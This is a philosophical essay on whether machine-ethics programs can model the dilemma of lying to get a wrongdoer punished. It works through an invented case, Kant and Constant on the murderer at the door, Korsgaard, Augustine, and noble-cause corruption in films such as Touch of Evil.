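# Whether algorithms can model moral dilemmas such as lying to punish a wrongdoer

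## The dilemma, and what it would mean for an algorithm to model it

Machine ethics tries to build programs that make or represent moral judgments. Much of this work concerns moral dilemmas, in which every available act breaks a moral rule or gives up something of moral weight. In one family of dilemmas, a person can see a wrongdoer punished only by lying. Philosophers have argued about such lies for centuries, novelists have built plots on them, and computer scientists have more recently written programs that return verdicts on them.

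In an invented case, Karl beat Vera's brother and left him disabled, and he has confessed this to Vera in private. There is no other evidence, her report of the confession would not be enough to convict him, and he will not offend again. In version 1, a court asks Vera whether she saw Karl at the scene. She did not, but if she lies and says she did, the court will convict him; otherwise he will go free. In version 2, Vera lies to Karl himself, telling him that a camera recorded him, so that he will confess to the police.

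### What counts as a lie

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional one, which has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Vera's yes to the court and her story about the camera both meet these conditions. A lie need not be false or be believed. Vera would still have lied to Karl if a camera had recorded him without her knowledge, or if he had not believed her story.

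Vera could also mislead people without lying. She could refuse to answer the court. On the traditional definition, staying silent isn't lying unless some convention turns the silence into an answer. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror committed perjury by failing to raise his hand in response to questions, because his silence counted as a no. Vera could also evade the question by talking about her brother's injuries, or she could palter, which means misleading someone with a true statement. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She truthfully replies that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out her date with the ex the night before. In version 2, Vera could palter by remarking to Karl that the shops on that street have cameras, if they do. He might still panic and confess. Some philosophers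 count palters as lies, so what a rule against lying allows Vera to do depends on the definition it uses.

The traditional definition is exact enough to write as a formula. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, built a logic with three operators. B(a, σ) means that agent a believes the sentence σ, I(a, σ) means that a intends σ, and C(a, b, σ) means that a communicates σ to b. Intentional sincere communication is then

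C(a, b, σ) ∧ B(a, σ) ∧ I(a, B(b, σ))

or in words: a tells b that σ, believes it, and intends b to believe it. A lie keeps the first and third parts and replaces the second with B(a, ¬σ), since the speaker now believes that σ is false. Put Vera for a, Karl for b and "a camera recorded you" for σ, and the formula describes version 2. Put the court for b and "I saw Karl there" for σ, and it describes version 1. But the formula contains nothing about what Karl did, or about why Vera lies. Sakama and colleagues do go on to define lies with objectives, which bring in the speaker's incentive. Someone still has to say what kind of objective Vera's is.

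### Punishment, revenge and defence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) defines legal punishment as the imposition of something burdensome and condemnatory on a supposed offender, for a supposed crime, by a person or body that claims the authority to impose it. Vera has no such authority over Karl. Hunt's *Punishment and Revenge* gives a similar example. If I slap a friend for offending my brother, people will say that I got back at him, not that I punished him. Parents and states, by contrast, do punish. Strictly, Vera does not punish Karl in either version; she gets the state to do it. Her lie is still a punitive lie, meaning one told so that a wrongdoer suffers for what he has already done.

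Whether she is also taking revenge depends on her motive. Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, defines revenge as deliberately injuring someone out of resentment at an injury that person did to the avenger or to somebody else, so acting out of resentment at the beating of a brother would count. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew five contrasts between revenge and retribution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) reports two that matter here. Revenge is personal, unlike retribution, and the avenger takes pleasure in the other's suffering, whereas a person who wants retribution may feel nothing in particular or may feel pleasure at justice being done.

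Rosebury rejects the second contrast. A mother whose child has been murdered might kill the murderer to ease her own pain, without enjoying it, and that would still be revenge. This seems right to me if ordinary usage is the test.

It leaves the personal character of revenge as the better way to distinguish it from retributive justice. In *Revenge*, Stainton (2006) also looks to motive, holding that someone who harms a wrongdoer without anger or malice, because he believes the harm is due, can be pursuing retributive justice. Vera could say the same word to the same court out of fury on her brother's behalf, or out of a conviction that nobody should get away with such a beating. A program that receives only her words and their effects cannot tell these motives apart.

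A person who defends herself or someone else acts to stop a harm that has not yet happened, and a lie told for that purpose is a protective lie. MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, traces a long tradition, from Plato to John Stuart Mill, that permits some protective lies, and a rival tradition, which includes Kant, that permits no lies. Writers in the permissive tradition usually argue that a lie can prevent more harm than it does to trust between people. Vera cannot easily use that argument, because Karl will not offend again and her lie therefore protects nobody from him.

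Theorists of punishment give two main reasons for making a wrongdoer suffer. One is deterrence, which means frightening people out of committing crimes. The other is desert, which is what a person ought to suffer or receive because of what he did, apart from any further benefit. To separate the two, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on retribution describes a judge who must sentence a rapist whom illness has left unable to rape again. The judge could send him to live on a tropical island, on condition that he regularly reports to a prison to be filmed in prison clothes. The public would see the films and believe he was serving hard time, so the sentence would still deter crime. Many people feel there is nonetheless some reason to treat him more harshly, and the reason they have in mind is desert, though critics suspect the feeling is only resentment.

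Karl, like the rapist, is now harmless. His conviction might still deter other people, and if Vera lied for that purpose, her lie would be protective, with Karl's punishment as the means. The case at issue here is harder, because she lies on the grounds that he deserves to suffer.

Even if he does deserve it, Vera may not be entitled to bring it about, because desert alone does not justify violating rights. The same entry reports an example from David Dolinko, a critic of retributivism, in which a father leaves nearly everything to a worthless son and a pittance to a loving one. The loving son may deserve half the estate, but that gives nobody a right to take it from his brother. Retributivists can reply that a criminal has forfeited, through his own wrongdoing, the right not to be punished. In Vera's case, the question is whether the wrongdoer has also forfeited the right to the truth.

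If it does, that helps her only in version 2, where she deceives the wrongdoer and the police then hear a true confession. In version 1 she deceives a court that has forfeited nothing, and Karl is not deceived because he knows what he did. It therefore matters whether the liar deceives the wrongdoer or an innocent third party, as well as whether she means to prevent a harm or to answer a past one. If Karl had been on his way to attack Vera's brother again, she might have lied to Karl about where her brother was, or lied to a taxi driver to stop him from taking Karl there. Both lies would be protective, and an argument that excuses them may not apply to the lies she actually tells.

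### What a model of the dilemma could be

Modeling Vera's dilemma could mean any of three tasks. The first is to predict what people judge. Given both versions, the program estimates how many people would excuse each lie, and a survey can check the estimate. The second is to derive what a stated moral theory implies. An absolute ban on lying, for example, implies that both lies are wrong, and a logician can check that inference. Whether the program represents the theory faithfully is a separate question, and often the contentious one. The third is to decide what Vera ought to do. This has no comparable check, because people who disagree about Vera will often disagree about what would show an answer to be correct.

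There are three main ways to build such a program. The first is for a programmer to write the rules by hand. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, call this approach top-down when programmers start from a specific ethical theory, and they note that ethical rules are usually default rules, which hold unless a stated exception applies. Suppose the program contains the rule that a lie is wrong unless it protects someone from harm. Under that rule, both lies in Vera's case are wrong, because neither protects anyone. If the programmer adds an exception for lies that lead a wrongdoer to confess, the lie in version 2 becomes permissible while the one in version 1 stays wrong. Logic programming methods such as answer set programming can work through exceptions like these, and a reader can see which rule produced the verdict. It is hard to know which exceptions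 to write, though, and the program needs a complete list. In a decade of discussions with American groups, MacIntyre found that people nearly all agreed on the form of the rule, which was "Never tell a lie" except when, followed by a list of exceptions that ended in "etc."

Another way is to calculate consequences. JEREMY, a program that Dyoub and colleagues describe, implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that yields the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone it affects. Another system in their survey weighs the good and bad effects of an event and subtracts the bad from the good. In Vera's case, the effects would include Karl's time in prison, the satisfaction of Vera and her brother, any deterrence of other people and, in version 1, the damage to trust in testimony. According to Rosebury, Jeremy Bentham held that the pleasure of vengeance is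 as good as any other of the same intensity, but always smaller than the pain it causes the victim. On that view, Vera's lie needs some further benefit, such as deterrence, to outweigh the harm. The calculation leaves out what Karl deserves unless the programmer adds it. The program is therefore open to a familiar objection to consequentialist theories of punishment, that with suitable numbers the same calculation would recommend framing an innocent man.

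The remaining way is to learn from human judgments. People supply cases with verdicts, and the system looks for a pattern that reproduces the verdicts. In inductive logic programming, the pattern is a set of readable rules derived from positive and negative examples and background knowledge. MedEthEx, an adviser on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take their medication, use this method to learn when one action takes precedence over another, given several duties of different weight. For Vera, the duties might be honesty and justice for her brother. Statistical systems, including language models, learn from far more material and do not normally produce rules that a person can read. Dyoub and colleagues objected to statistical learning partly for that reason, and partly because a correlation between cases and verdicts does not explain the verdicts. Both kinds of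 system depend on their examples. If every excusable lie in the examples was told to protect someone, the system has little basis for judging Vera's.

A program can do well at one of the three tasks and badly at another. JEREMY may derive exactly what act utilitarianism implies, but it could still predict people's judgments poorly, since critics of the theory complain that its verdicts do not always match people's intuitions. Its designers responded to such criticism by building W.D., a second system that follows several duties instead of one. Derivation can also succeed without settling a decision. Dyoub and colleagues describe a project that compared ethical codes for hospital robots using a theorem prover, a program for constructing and checking proofs. Under the harshest code, the robots ended one patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people and delayed another patient's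 costly pain medication. Under the most benevolent code, they did neither. The prover can establish what each code leads to, but rejecting the harsh one also requires the premise that its results are unacceptable, which somebody has to supply.

Prediction has the same limit. Suppose a system learns from thousands of verdicts and correctly predicts that most people would excuse Vera in both versions. They might excuse her because they are angry at Karl, and philosophers disagree about how much weight such anger deserves as evidence of what is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal punishment, some critics of retributivism argue that retributive emotions evolved because they stabilised cooperation, so it would be a coincidence if they also tracked moral truth. Others reply that this argument would count against consequentialism too, since consequentialists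 also rely on intuitions with an evolutionary history. Predicting verdicts about Vera more accurately would not settle this disagreement.

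## The murderer at the door: whether wrongdoers are owed the truth

If Karl has forfeited the right to the truth, Vera does not wrong him by lying that there was a camera. The best-known dispute over who has a right to the truth dates from 1797, when the German philosopher Immanuel Kant answered the French writer Benjamin Constant. They disagreed about whether it is wrong to lie to save a man from a murderer. Both gave general reasons, which computer scientists have since turned into logic programs. Those reasons may or may not apply to a lie told to punish someone.

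Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, traces the murderer example to the Hebrew Bible and Xenophon, and compares its standing in the eighteenth century to that of trolley cases today. In a children's storybook of 1792, a captain with a sword bursts into a room looking for his servant, whom he suspects of stealing his dog, while the servant hides in a locked wardrobe. In Constant's version, a murderer asks us whether our friend, whom he is pursuing, is hiding in our house. (Neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door, so the usual name for the case is a mistake.) Constant added that a certain German philosopher thought it a crime to lie to this murderer. According to Timmermann, Kant had never published such a view, but he accepted that it was his and defended it.

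### Constant's principle

Constant believed that an unconditional duty to tell the truth "would make all society impossible." Kant (1797), in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, quotes his alternative, which has three steps:

1. A duty in one person corresponds to a right in another, so where nobody has a right, nobody has a duty.
2. The duty to tell the truth therefore holds only towards a person who has a right to the truth.
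3. Nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

It follows that the murderer has no right to learn where the friend is, and that a lie to him breaks no duty.

Constant thought that a true principle should never be given up. When one seems unworkable, he argued, we have failed to find the "middle principle" that connects it to actual cases. His example was the principle that laws bind only the people who helped to make them. Everyone can take part directly in a tiny society, but applying the principle to a large one would be ruinous without the middle principle that people may take part through representatives. Presumably the right to the truth was his middle principle for truthfulness, although Kant accused him of abandoning the original principle. In a programmer's terms, Constant made truthfulness a default rule, with an exception for hearers who have no right to the truth.

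Step 3 denies everyone, wrongdoer or not, a right to a truth that injures others. The murderer has no right to know where the friend is because of what will happen if he finds out, not because he forfeited the right to the truth by setting out to kill. An honest neighbour who would innocently repeat the answer to the murderer has no right to it either. The murderer keeps his right to harmless truths, so step 3 doesn't permit anyone to lie to him about the time.

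Two earlier British writers handled similar cases differently. Samuel Johnson, whom MacIntyre quotes, would also deceive a murderer who asked which way a man had gone, but his reason was a "previous obligation not to betray a man to a murderer." For Johnson, the obligation to the victim outranks the duty to be truthful, whether or not the murderer has a right to the truth. Adam Smith discussed a traveller who promises a highwayman money to save his own life, a case that Timmermann (2025) discusses alongside Constant's in the *Introduction* to his book on Kant's essay. Smith thought it absurd for a judge to enforce the promise, but he thought most people would feel that the traveller owed it some regard. If Smith is right, Constant's first step is false, because part of a duty can remain when the other person has no right to its performance. Vera might owe Karl some honesty even if he could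 not complain about her lie.

### Kant's reply

Kant began by rejecting the phrase "a right to the truth." Whether a statement is true does not depend on anybody's will, so truth is not something we can grant to one person and refuse to another. A person can only be truthful, which means saying what he believes. If the householder believes that his friend is upstairs and says so, he has done his duty even if the friend has already left.

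Kant then narrowed the case to one where the householder must answer yes or no because, as Timmermann explains, the murderer threatens to kill him too. Kant conceded that someone who lies under such compulsion does no wrong to the person who compels him, which is most of what Constant wanted. But he argued that the lie still wrongs mankind. A liar, as far as he can, makes people stop believing statements in general. Rights founded on contract would then lose their force, since contracts depend on people's declarations, and this would wrong everyone. Kant thought even the smallest exception would make the laws of contract uncertain and useless. He even said that a man who wants to consider possible exceptions before promising to speak truthfully is already a potential liar.

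*Between formal wrongs and fatal truths* (Sánchez Polo, 2026), a review of Timmermann's book, explains the argument by distinguishing two kinds of wrong. A material wrong violates a particular person's right, while a formal wrong violates a more abstract right that belongs to humanity. The lie to the murderer is only a formal wrong, but Kant considered that worse than an injustice to an individual. Kant's essay is about law, however. *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence* (Mahon, 2003) points out that Kant set aside in a footnote his separate ethical argument that a liar violates a duty to himself.

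This is a weak argument against the householder's lie. One lie to a murderer will not make people distrust contracts. Kant may mean that a general right to lie would have this effect, but people could know that everyone may lie to murderers and still trust one another's contracts. Timmermann calls the argument "woefully inadequate philosophically" and notes that the theologian Johann David Michaelis had published it in 1750. Mertens (2016), in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, agrees that nobody can salvage Kant's position, but values Kant's essay for what it reveals about his philosophy of law, in which truthfulness is necessary for any legal order.

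The argument is much better against Vera's lie to the court. Courts rely on testimony, and if people were generally allowed to testify falsely against those they knew to be guilty, courts would be less able to find out who is guilty. Her lie to Karl has little or no such effect. Kant would still condemn it, and more readily than the householder's lie, because nobody is forcing her to speak and she can simply not mention a camera.

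Telling the truth may get the friend killed. Kant responded by distinguishing harming someone from wronging him. He argued that if the householder answers truthfully and the friend dies, the truth has harmed the friend by accident, but the householder has not wronged him, because he was not free to say anything else. Kant judged a liar differently. Suppose the householder says that his friend is not in the house, unaware that the friend has just slipped out, and the murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant held the householder legally responsible for this death, because neighbours might have caught the murderer searching the house if the householder had told the truth. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, quotes a similar case from Kant's ethics. A servant, under instructions, tells a visitor that his master is not at home, and the master sneaks off and commits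 a crime that the watchman sent to arrest him would have prevented. Kant assigned part of the blame to the servant.

By the same reasoning, if Karl believed Vera's lie about the camera, drove off in a panic and killed a cyclist, she would be partly responsible for the death. But if she told him nothing and he stayed free, she would not be responsible for that.

As a reason against lying, though, this is circular. The householder is to blame for what follows if he lies, but not if he tells the truth, because telling the truth is his duty. That already assumes the lie is wrong. Korsgaard gives a reason that isn't circular. Someone who tells other people the facts leaves them to decide what to do, and they are responsible for their decisions. A liar tries to control the outcome himself, so he is responsible for it, good or bad, at least in his own conscience. She adds that people may sometimes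 want to take this risk.

### Two tests for a lie

Kant published his two best-known tests of right action in 1785, but his essay does not apply them. They offer a stronger case against lying than the essay does, and Korsgaard argues that they give different answers about lying to the murderer.

A maxim is the principle a person acts on, such as "I will make a false promise whenever I need money." It passes the universal-law test if one could will, without contradiction, that everyone act on it. Philosophers disagree about what sort of contradiction Kant meant. Korsgaard takes it to be a practical one, meaning that the action would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone used it for that purpose. If everyone who needed money made false promises, lenders wouldn't believe them and would keep their money. Most lies fail in the same way, because they deceive only where people usually tell the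 truth. A tall story told as a joke passes, since it can amuse people who don't believe it.

The test at first seems to support Kant when applied to the householder, whose maxim might be "I will lie to a murderer who asks for his victim, to save the victim." If everyone acted on this maxim, a murderer who announced himself would expect a lie, and the lie would protect nobody.

Kant's formula of humanity requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By humanity he meant the capacity to choose one's ends by reason. Korsgaard draws a test from his remarks on false promises: an action wrongs a person if that person could not possibly agree to it, whether or not they would mind it. Suppose you ask a friend for a loan and falsely promise to repay it next week. She sees through you and wants you to have the money anyway, but she still cannot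 accept the false promise. If she tells you to forget the promise and take the money, she is making you a gift, and if she keeps quiet, she is only pretending to accept the promise. Agreeing to something requires knowing what is going on, which deception prevents, and having some power over it, which force prevents.

Every lie fails this test, including a lie to a murderer, because a person cannot agree to a deception that would not work if he knew about it. Kant thought lying was worse than force because lying uses a person's reason as a tool. Korsgaard suggests that kicking the murderer off the porch, if one could do it without seriously hurting him, would treat him more like a human being than lying to him would.

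Guilt doesn't change this. Kant wrote that we must never deny a wrongdoer all moral worth, because that would assume he could never improve, and Korsgaard concludes that a person cannot forfeit the respect we owe to his reason. So Karl is still owed that respect. In version 2, Vera uses his fear to get a confession from him, and he cannot agree to that. In version 1, she treats the judge and jury the same way, using their reasoning to get him into prison.

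### Lying to a liar

Korsgaard's defence of the householder starts from the fact that a murderer who hopes to find his victim by asking questions will not usually say that he is a murderer. He relies on the householder to assume something innocent, such as a family emergency. Even if everyone lied to murderers and he knew this, he would still expect a true answer, because he thinks the householder does not know what he is. The lie therefore works even as a universal practice, and the maxim of lying to a deceiver to counteract his deception passes the universal-law test. Korsgaard admits that the maxim evades the test more than it passes it, since the deceiver has put himself in a position that universalization cannot reach. There is now a machine proof of her argument, although *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues against her that the universal-law test does commit Kant to his claim about lying.

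The lie also satisfies Kant's publicity criterion, which requires that a maxim can be announced in advance without defeating its purpose. Korsgaard points out that if the householder promised always to say the opposite of what he believed, a murderer could work out the truth from his answer. In her view, he should announce instead that he will say whatever is necessary to conceal the truth.

This argument applies only if the murderer conceals his purpose. If he announces that he has come to kill your friend, Korsgaard thinks you can only refuse to answer, whether or not the friend is in the house. If he extorts an answer by force, you may lie as a form of self-defence.

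Timmermann objects to making permission to lie depend on the murderer's duplicity. He asks why, if we may lie to a deceitful murderer, we may not lie to an honest one. He adds that the murderer in the traditional examples comes openly, brandishing a weapon. This second point does little to weaken Korsgaard's view, because a man who demands an answer at sword-point is extorting it, and she allows lying to him. The first is harder to rebut, because an honest murderer is just as dangerous to the friend, and refusing to answer him may give the friend away.

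The idea that a lie can be self-defence appears in Kant's lectures on ethics from the late 1770s. If everyone meant well, he said, nobody would have any reason to lie. But people are malicious and will abuse our truthfulness, so where silence cannot save me, "my lie is a weapon of defense." He even taught that an untruth told to someone who lies to you or bullies you is not a lie, provided you do not specifically say that your words will be true, because such a person should not expect the truth. Timmermann explains that Kant then believed lying was wrong because it broke a tacit social contract for exchanging information, so some untruths did not count as lies. By the 1790s he considered truthfulness a duty to oneself, which no longer allowed this exception. Mahon warns that Kant based the lectures on another philosopher's textbooks and was not necessarily advancing his own views.

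Bok's *Lying* (1999) has separate chapters on lies in a crisis, lying to liars and lying to enemies. Constant's example combines all three. The murderer is a liar (on Korsgaard's telling) and an enemy, and he has caused a crisis, so people can agree that the householder may lie to him without agreeing on why. Korsgaard's argument relies only on his being a liar, and she tests it on a liar who is neither an enemy nor a danger. A philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey to find people who meet his criteria for a gift. You don't meet the criteria, but you know what he is doing and could get the money by lying. By her reasoning, you may tell this lie too, provided the exchange takes place outside any institution and you have not sworn to your answers.

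She accepts this and sees an advantage in it. Because the permission comes from the other person's methods, it doesn't allow anyone to lie to people just because their purposes seem bad. The murderer's purpose matters later, as a reason to use the permission. The householder has a duty to help his friend, and out of self-respect he should not let anyone use his honesty as a resource for evil. He has no comparable reason to lie to the philanthropist. Korsgaard thinks that even a householder who told the murderer the truth would have no part in the crime and would not deserve punishment for it.

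Kant's universal-law test, then, permits the lie to the murderer, but his formula of humanity condemns it. Korsgaard's solution is a two-level theory modelled on John Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls separated ideal theory, which assumes that everyone will act justly and that conditions are favourable, from non-ideal theory, which covers what to do when people or conditions fall short. In Korsgaard's version, the formula of humanity is the ideal, and we should live up to it in ordinary life. Where doing so would make us tools of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards. Even then the universal-law test applies, so nobody may do what others in the same circumstances could not also do. Kant treated war in a similar way, since he allowed nations to fight but drew up laws of war that had peace as their long-range goal.

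Korsgaard objects to a simpler theory, which would let us lie whenever the consequences of not lying would be very bad. It would leave us to guess how bad is bad enough, she argues, and if very bad consequences justify a lie, it is hard to see why slightly bad ones do not. She also thinks her own theory explains why someone who was right to lie may still regret it, since the lie departs from a standard that person identifies with.

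### From resisting evil to punishing it

Constant, Kant and Korsgaard all wrote about a murder that had not yet happened. Vera's lies concern a beating that is over, so applying their arguments to her extends them beyond the case they were made for.

Vera hides from Karl the fact that there was no camera. If Constant's principle counts only future injuries, this truth injures nobody, because Karl will not offend again, and he has as much right to it as anyone. If the truth counts as injuring her brother, because he will never see Karl punished, then Karl has no right to it. But Vera's honest "no" in court would injure her brother in the same way, so the court would have no right to the truth either, and any witness could lie whenever an honest answer might let a guilty man go. A witness could also use the principle to lie for a guilty friend, since prison injures people.

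A defender of Constant who wants to excuse the lie to Karl but condemn the lie to the court would need a different principle, perhaps that a person who does serious wrong forfeits the right to the truth about matters connected with that wrong. Many people may find that plausible, but Constant's argument does not support it, because in that argument the murderer lacks a right to the answer because of the harm it would do. It is also unclear how far such a forfeiture would go. Karl's own lawyer would surely wrong him by making up a camera to get him to confess, although a lawyer has special duties to a client that Vera does not have. Johnson's approach does not help Vera either. The householder already had an obligation not to betray his friend, but it is doubtful that Vera has an obligation to her brother to get Karl punished.

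Korsgaard's argument fits the lie to Karl badly, whether or not the lie is meant to punish him. Karl confessed to Vera, so he knows that she knows what he did, which puts him in the position of the murderer who announces his intent. If everyone who heard such a confession invented a recording, culprits would learn to distrust these stories. The test may not be decisive, since a frightened man might not dare to assume that the camera was imaginary. But Vera cannot use the argument that saved the householder. She might say that she is counteracting Karl's deception of the police, but the householder's lie survived universalization because the murderer thought he had concealed his intent from the person he was questioning, and Karl has no such belief about Vera.

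The lie to the court is harder to justify. The court has deceived nobody, and if all witnesses who knew that a defendant was guilty claimed to have seen him at the scene, courts would stop believing such claims. Vera could narrow her maxim to witnesses who have heard a true confession when no other evidence exists, and there might be too few of them for courts to notice. Deciding how much detail a maxim may contain is a familiar difficulty for the test. Even the more lenient view in Kant's lectures would not help her, since a witness normally swears to tell the truth, and Korsgaard assumed that no oath or institution was involved when she permitted deceiving the philanthropist.

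Vera might still argue, from the idea behind the two-level theory, that honesty would make her a tool of evil, because a truthful answer frees Karl. But Korsgaard's murderer is trying to use the householder's honesty to commit a crime, and Vera's honesty would not assist any further crime. *Lying, Deception and Kant* describes Korsgaard's exception as one for defending oneself or another against evil, and on that description it does not cover Vera.

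Rawls listed punishment, alongside war, among the subjects of non-ideal theory, and Korsgaard holds that her arguments about lying also apply to the use of coercion against evildoers. A full two-level theory would therefore need principles for punishing people, and perhaps some of them would permit deception. Those principles would still have to pass the universal-law test, and the publicity criterion shows how hard that would be in version 1. A householder can tell everyone that he lies to murderers and still deceive a murderer who thinks his purpose is hidden. But if a court announced that witnesses may lie about guilty men, it would learn nothing by asking Vera whether she saw Karl.

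## The detective who frames a guilty man: lying in order to punish

Constant and Kant argued about a lie that might prevent a murder, whereas in Orson Welles's film *Touch of Evil* (1958), a policeman fakes evidence after a murder. A car bomb kills two people in a town on the border between Mexico and the United States. The policeman, Captain Hank Quinlan, suspects Manolo Sanchez, a young Mexican who has secretly married the daughter of one of the victims. While the police question Sanchez at his apartment, Quinlan's assistant finds two sticks of dynamite in a shoebox. But Miguel Vargas, a Mexican prosecutor, had knocked over the same box a few minutes earlier and seen that it was empty. Vargas goes through Quinlan's old cases and concludes that he planted evidence in many of them.

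The audience learns that Sanchez has confessed to the bombing only at the end of the film, after Quinlan is dead and disgraced. In the closing dialogue, which Macmillan's *Touch of Evil video essay* reproduces in part, a man remarks that Quinlan framed Sanchez but "didn't even need to." Viewers hear of the confession only secondhand, and people in police custody sometimes confess falsely. If the confession is true, the dynamite in the box, which was not Sanchez's, was false evidence that Quinlan produced against the man who did set the bomb.

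Quinlan is also a bigot and later commits murder, so it is easy to condemn him for reasons unrelated to the planted dynamite. The harder case is a milder Quinlan who plants it only because he thinks a killer deserves prison. He means to deceive a judge and jury who have done nothing wrong, so his lie can't be defended by arguing that a wrongdoer has forfeited the right to the truth, or by Korsgaard's argument about deceiving a deceiver.

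Vera's lie to the court has the same structure. She did not see Karl at the scene, but he was there. Unlike Quinlan, who is guessing, she knows what Karl did because he told her. She also has no official duty to gather evidence honestly, although she does have a duty to testify honestly.

### Augustine on lying to catch liars

In *To Consentius, Against Lying*, written in about 420, Augustine opposed a plan to trap wrongdoers by deceit. The Priscillianists, a Christian sect that Catholics considered heretical, thought it right to conceal their beliefs by lying, even under oath. Some Catholics wanted to find them by posing as Priscillianists. Augustine told his correspondent Consentius that this was wrong, even if there was no other way to find them.

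Augustine asked how anyone could rightly prosecute lies with a lie, and whether we should prosecute robbery by robbery too. The comparison alone proves little, because a state may lock up a kidnapper even though locking people up is what the kidnapper did. His argument also needs the claim that some acts are wrong whatever the motive. Feeding a poor man is good if you do it out of pity and bad if you do it to show off, but Augustine thought that theft, adultery and false witness are wrong in themselves. He did allow that motive affects how bad they are. A man who steals out of pity is less guilty than one who steals out of greed, but neither should have stolen.

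Two of his examples come close to Vera's. In one, a man sells false testimony that saves guilty people from judges who would condemn them, and gives the money to the poor. In the other, a man suppresses a true will and forges a new one, so that the legacy goes to people who will feed the hungry instead of to unworthy heirs who do no good with it. The forger, like Quinlan, could say that he is giving people what they deserve. The false witness deceives a judge, as Quinlan would, but to show mercy rather than to punish. Anyone who excuses Quinlan because he was sure of the right outcome has to explain why a merciful witness, equally sure of a different outcome, may not lie too.

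Augustine also argued that lying to catch heretics undermines trust. If a heretic converts, he will learn that the man who now teaches him once lied to him. The teacher will say that he lied only to catch him, but the convert will have no way to know whether he is lying again. Augustine warned that every brother would eventually become suspect to every other. Unlike his appeals to scripture, this argument needs no religious premise, so it also applies to the police. A jury that knows a detective plants evidence on guilty men has less reason to believe him when he finds real evidence.

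The Priscillianists held that people owe the truth only to their neighbours, meaning fellow believers. Augustine answered that we should regard every man as what we wish him to become. He allowed withholding some truths from an outsider, but not telling him falsehoods. On this view, Karl has not lost his claim to honesty, so Vera may refuse to discuss cameras with him but may not make one up.

Augustine would reject the defense that Vera's lie is a small wrong that corrects a large one. He called such acts "compensative sins" and admitted that they tempted him. He was strongly moved by the case of a sick man who asks whether his son is alive, when the news of the son's death would kill him, but even then he would not lie. He argued that if we may sin a little so that others do not sin more, anyone can make us do anything by threatening something worse. This is a good reply to a person who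 lies to prevent a crime. Vera has a weaker case than that person, because Karl's crime is over and her lie would add a wrong without preventing one.

The detective's lie to the court would also be perjury if she had sworn to tell the truth. Augustine was dismayed that learned men drew up rules for when to commit perjury, and he asked even people who defend some lies to stop short of false oaths.

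### Dirty means to good ends

Augustine believed that a person can always avoid sin, whatever the consequences, but the criminologist Carl Klockars denied that police officers can always stay innocent. *The Dirty Harry Problem* (Klockars, 1980) defines a genuine moral dilemma as a situation from which one cannot emerge innocent no matter what one does, even by walking away. An officer faces one when the end is urgent and unquestionably good and only a dirty means will achieve it.

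Klockars took the name from the 1971 film *Dirty Harry*, in which a San Francisco detective tortures a kidnapper to find out where he has hidden a girl. Police misconduct for a good end is also called noble-cause corruption, and *Never run when you are right*, a blog post about police whistleblowers, notes that people often summarise it as the Dirty Harry problem. The name covers both the officer who breaks the law to save a victim and the officer who breaks it to convict a culprit. But Harry is trying to save a girl who may still be alive, while Quinlan is trying to punish a man for two deaths.

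Klockars's conditions separate these cases fairly well. Finding a kidnapped girl is urgent, but it is hard to say why punishing Sanchez is. The confession also showed that planting dynamite was not the only means. Vera meets the condition about means better than Quinlan does, because there is no other evidence against Karl. But if telling Karl about an imaginary camera would make him confess, she does not need to commit perjury. The dispute is over whether punishing a harmless man is unquestionably good.

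Where the conditions do hold, Klockars thought the problem insoluble, and that attempts to remove it by redefining the goals of the police or justifying unconstitutional means inevitably fail. In a later book, *Idea of Police*, Klockars (1985) held that democracies give the police a right to use dirty and even illegal means for good ends, because noble institutions mostly cannot secure their own survival. But he also concluded that officers who use dirty means must be punished, even when the end was morally compelling, since otherwise misconduct would spread. So Klockars would have had Quinlan punished even though Sanchez was guilty.

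If an officer did what he had to do, it is unclear what he deserves punishment for. The same puzzle arises in politics, where correct action must sometimes conflict with profound moral norms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* explains. Even people who accept that such cases exist disagree about whether to punish those who act in them. According to de Wijze (2013) in *Punishing 'Dirty Hands'*, they disagree because the usual justifications of punishment do not fit someone who does wrong in order to do right.

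Klockars's proposal makes more sense as a way of restraining officers than as a judgment of what each of them deserves. An officer who expects punishment will use dirty means only when he thinks the end is worth losing his job or freedom. The threat is useful, but it won't stop a man like Quinlan, who expects to get away with it.

### Whether the guilty man's desert can justify the lie

The simplest defence of Quinlan is that Sanchez gets what he deserves. A court that knew everything would have convicted him, and the dynamite leads the court to the same verdict. Dolinko's example of the two sons showed that one person's desert does not entitle another to violate rights, but Quinlan can answer that he, like Vera, leaves the punishing to the state, which has the right to punish murderers.

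His opponent can reply that the state has this right only over people whose guilt it has established. Several legal philosophers whom Ho surveys tie a guilty verdict to rational or justified belief, and one of them, Ross, requires a belief that would be rational given the admissible evidence. The planted dynamite could satisfy this requirement. Jurors who see dynamite from the suspect's bathroom, and have no reason to suspect the police, may rationally believe that he is guilty. But they would have believed it just as firmly of an innocent man. If Quinlan plants dynamite on everybody he strongly suspects, the dynamite is evidence only that he suspects the defendant, and jurors who treat it as physical support for his opinion are counting that opinion twice.

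Vera's false yes also has this defect, because she could say it of anyone. Her lie to Karl is different because an innocent man who hears about a camera usually knows that it cannot have recorded him, so whether he confesses depends partly on whether he did it. The police then get a confession from the culprit himself and can check its details. This makes version 2 a better way of reaching the truth, but it does not answer the objection that she is manipulating Karl.

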